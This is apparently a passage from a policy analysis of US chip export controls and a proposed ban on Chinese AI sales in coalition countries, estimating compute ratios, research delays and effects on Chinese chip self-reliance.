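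Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the best counterexample, since the company says it trained the model using only Chinese chips. Large training runs on domestic hardware are possible. But Meituan's success does not show how long the run took or how many extra chips and engineers it needed, and a company can train one large model this way and still fall behind rivals that run more experiments. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research, cited by EconoTimes, thinks Chinese chips can handle some of the work of serving customers, but that frontier training needs more advanced processors. Sun expects DeepSeek to cope better than Z.ai or Moonshot because it designs its software and hardware to work efficiently together.

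The shortage is due to low domestic production. Hudson Institute, an American think tank that favours tight controls, cites estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will equal 62,000–160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or roughly 0.9–2.3% of the American total of about 6.89 million. The gap in computing power already available is smaller, because Chinese companies have bought, rented and smuggled American chips for years. EconoTimes cites one tracker's estimate that the American share of the world's AI computing power is about 70% and China's is 10%. Roughly a third of the computing power inside China comes from chips that got around the controls, though any estimate of smuggling is very uncertain.

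### Lost sales and lost chips on the same scale

Rhodium Group modelled two American policies. Under the more lenient one, Chinese companies could rent computing power from the big American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the United States would enforce its limits on renting and its ban on smuggling, and withdraw licences for one of Nvidia's better chips, the H200. The table gives the ratio of computing power in the United States to all the computing power available to Chinese companies.

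| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renting through American clouds | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would raise the 2027 ratio of American to Chinese computing power from 6:1 to 12:1. If American computing power stayed the same, Chinese companies would have half as much as they would without strict enforcement.

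Epoch AI's work on algorithms offers a way to turn that into time. It estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A lab with half the chips would therefore reach each level about eight months late. The equivalent delay from a ban, if a lab's research budget falls by a fraction x and all of that budget buys computing power, is

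delay = 8 months × log₂(1 / (1 − x)).

Losing every overseas customer would have cost MiniMax 4% of its research budget in the first half of 2026 and delayed it by about two weeks. The upper bound, which assumes no savings on servers, is 24% of the budget and a delay of just over three months.

The eight-month figure may be too low, because labs also need chips for the experiments that lead to better methods. It may be too high for a lab that can concentrate scarce chips on its most important work. Either way, the delay is months, so even strict input denial would slow a Chinese programme rather than stop it.

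### Would exclusion strengthen chip controls?

The best case for combining market exclusion with chip controls is that labs can get around part of a chip shortage by paying more. Prices for controlled chips inside China have already risen, according to EconoTimes. A specialist lab with less revenue could afford fewer of them. It would also buy fewer Chinese chips, which would leave Huawei less money for its next generation of chips.

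The American technology policy institute ITIF (2025) argues that the US market alone is too small to support competitive American high-tech firms, which need foreign sales to pay for their next products. If the same applies to China, exclusion could gradually weaken Chinese labs and chipmakers as their costs rise, even though its effect today is small.

Tencent's experience suggests that, for now, exclusion would do little to slow research. A company that already has more money than it can spend on good chips can lose some of it without cutting much research. Specialist labs are poorer, but in 2026 they too raised far more from investors than they earned in coalition countries. Exclusion would add more pressure if investors became cautious or Chinese chips became plentiful, because money would then limit research again.

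Exclusion can even ease a lab's shortage of computing power. Suppose a lab like DeepSeek uses 70% of its computing power for training and 30% to serve customers, with a third of that 30% going to customers in the coalition. A ban would free 10% of the lab's computing power. If all of it were suitable for training, training capacity would grow by a seventh, from 70% to 80% of the total. A lab that serves customers on weaker chips would gain less, but the ban would still partly offset the coalition's chip controls.

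The argument that outside pressure speeds up self-reliance is mostly about chips. The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, argues that export controls pushed Chinese companies to develop more efficient methods and an independent industry, though it concedes that the controls bought time. Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, whose company stood to gain from more sales to China, made a similar case. On the other side, Anthropic, which would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, argues that the United States can safely slow its own frontier work only if China slows too.

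Rhodium's scenarios allow a rough test of Huang's argument. If strict controls are the only thing that makes Chinese chip output grow fast, which is the assumption most favourable to him, the gap in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either strict controls or a lenient policy with slow growth. Until then, strict controls would have given the coalition a larger lead. After 2030, however, China would have its own supply, and chip controls would become much less effective. The self-reliance argument is therefore weak if the coalition needs a lead for only a few years, and much stronger if it needs one for decades.

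A ban on Chinese AI sales in coalition countries would probably do little to speed up China's move to domestic chips, since Beijing already has strong reasons to make its own. The strongest argument that it would is that Chinese labs would lose demanding customers. Programmers in coalition countries can compare Chinese models with the best American ones every day, so labs need strong models to keep them. Labs that served only Chinese companies would compete mainly with each other and could settle for models that run well on domestic chips. Beijing could also use the ban to persuade reluctant companies to buy Huawei's products. Greater use of domestic chips would help the Chinese chip industry, but it might also leave the labs' models somewhat further from the frontier.

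Lau expects domestic suppliers to catch up eventually, according to 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). Until they do, chips are also the better reward for joining a halt. Alibaba and Tencent could use them to run existing models for Chinese customers, which would be worth more to both companies than regaining their small Western AI sales. The coalition would need inspectors to make sure nobody used the chips to train the next frontier model.
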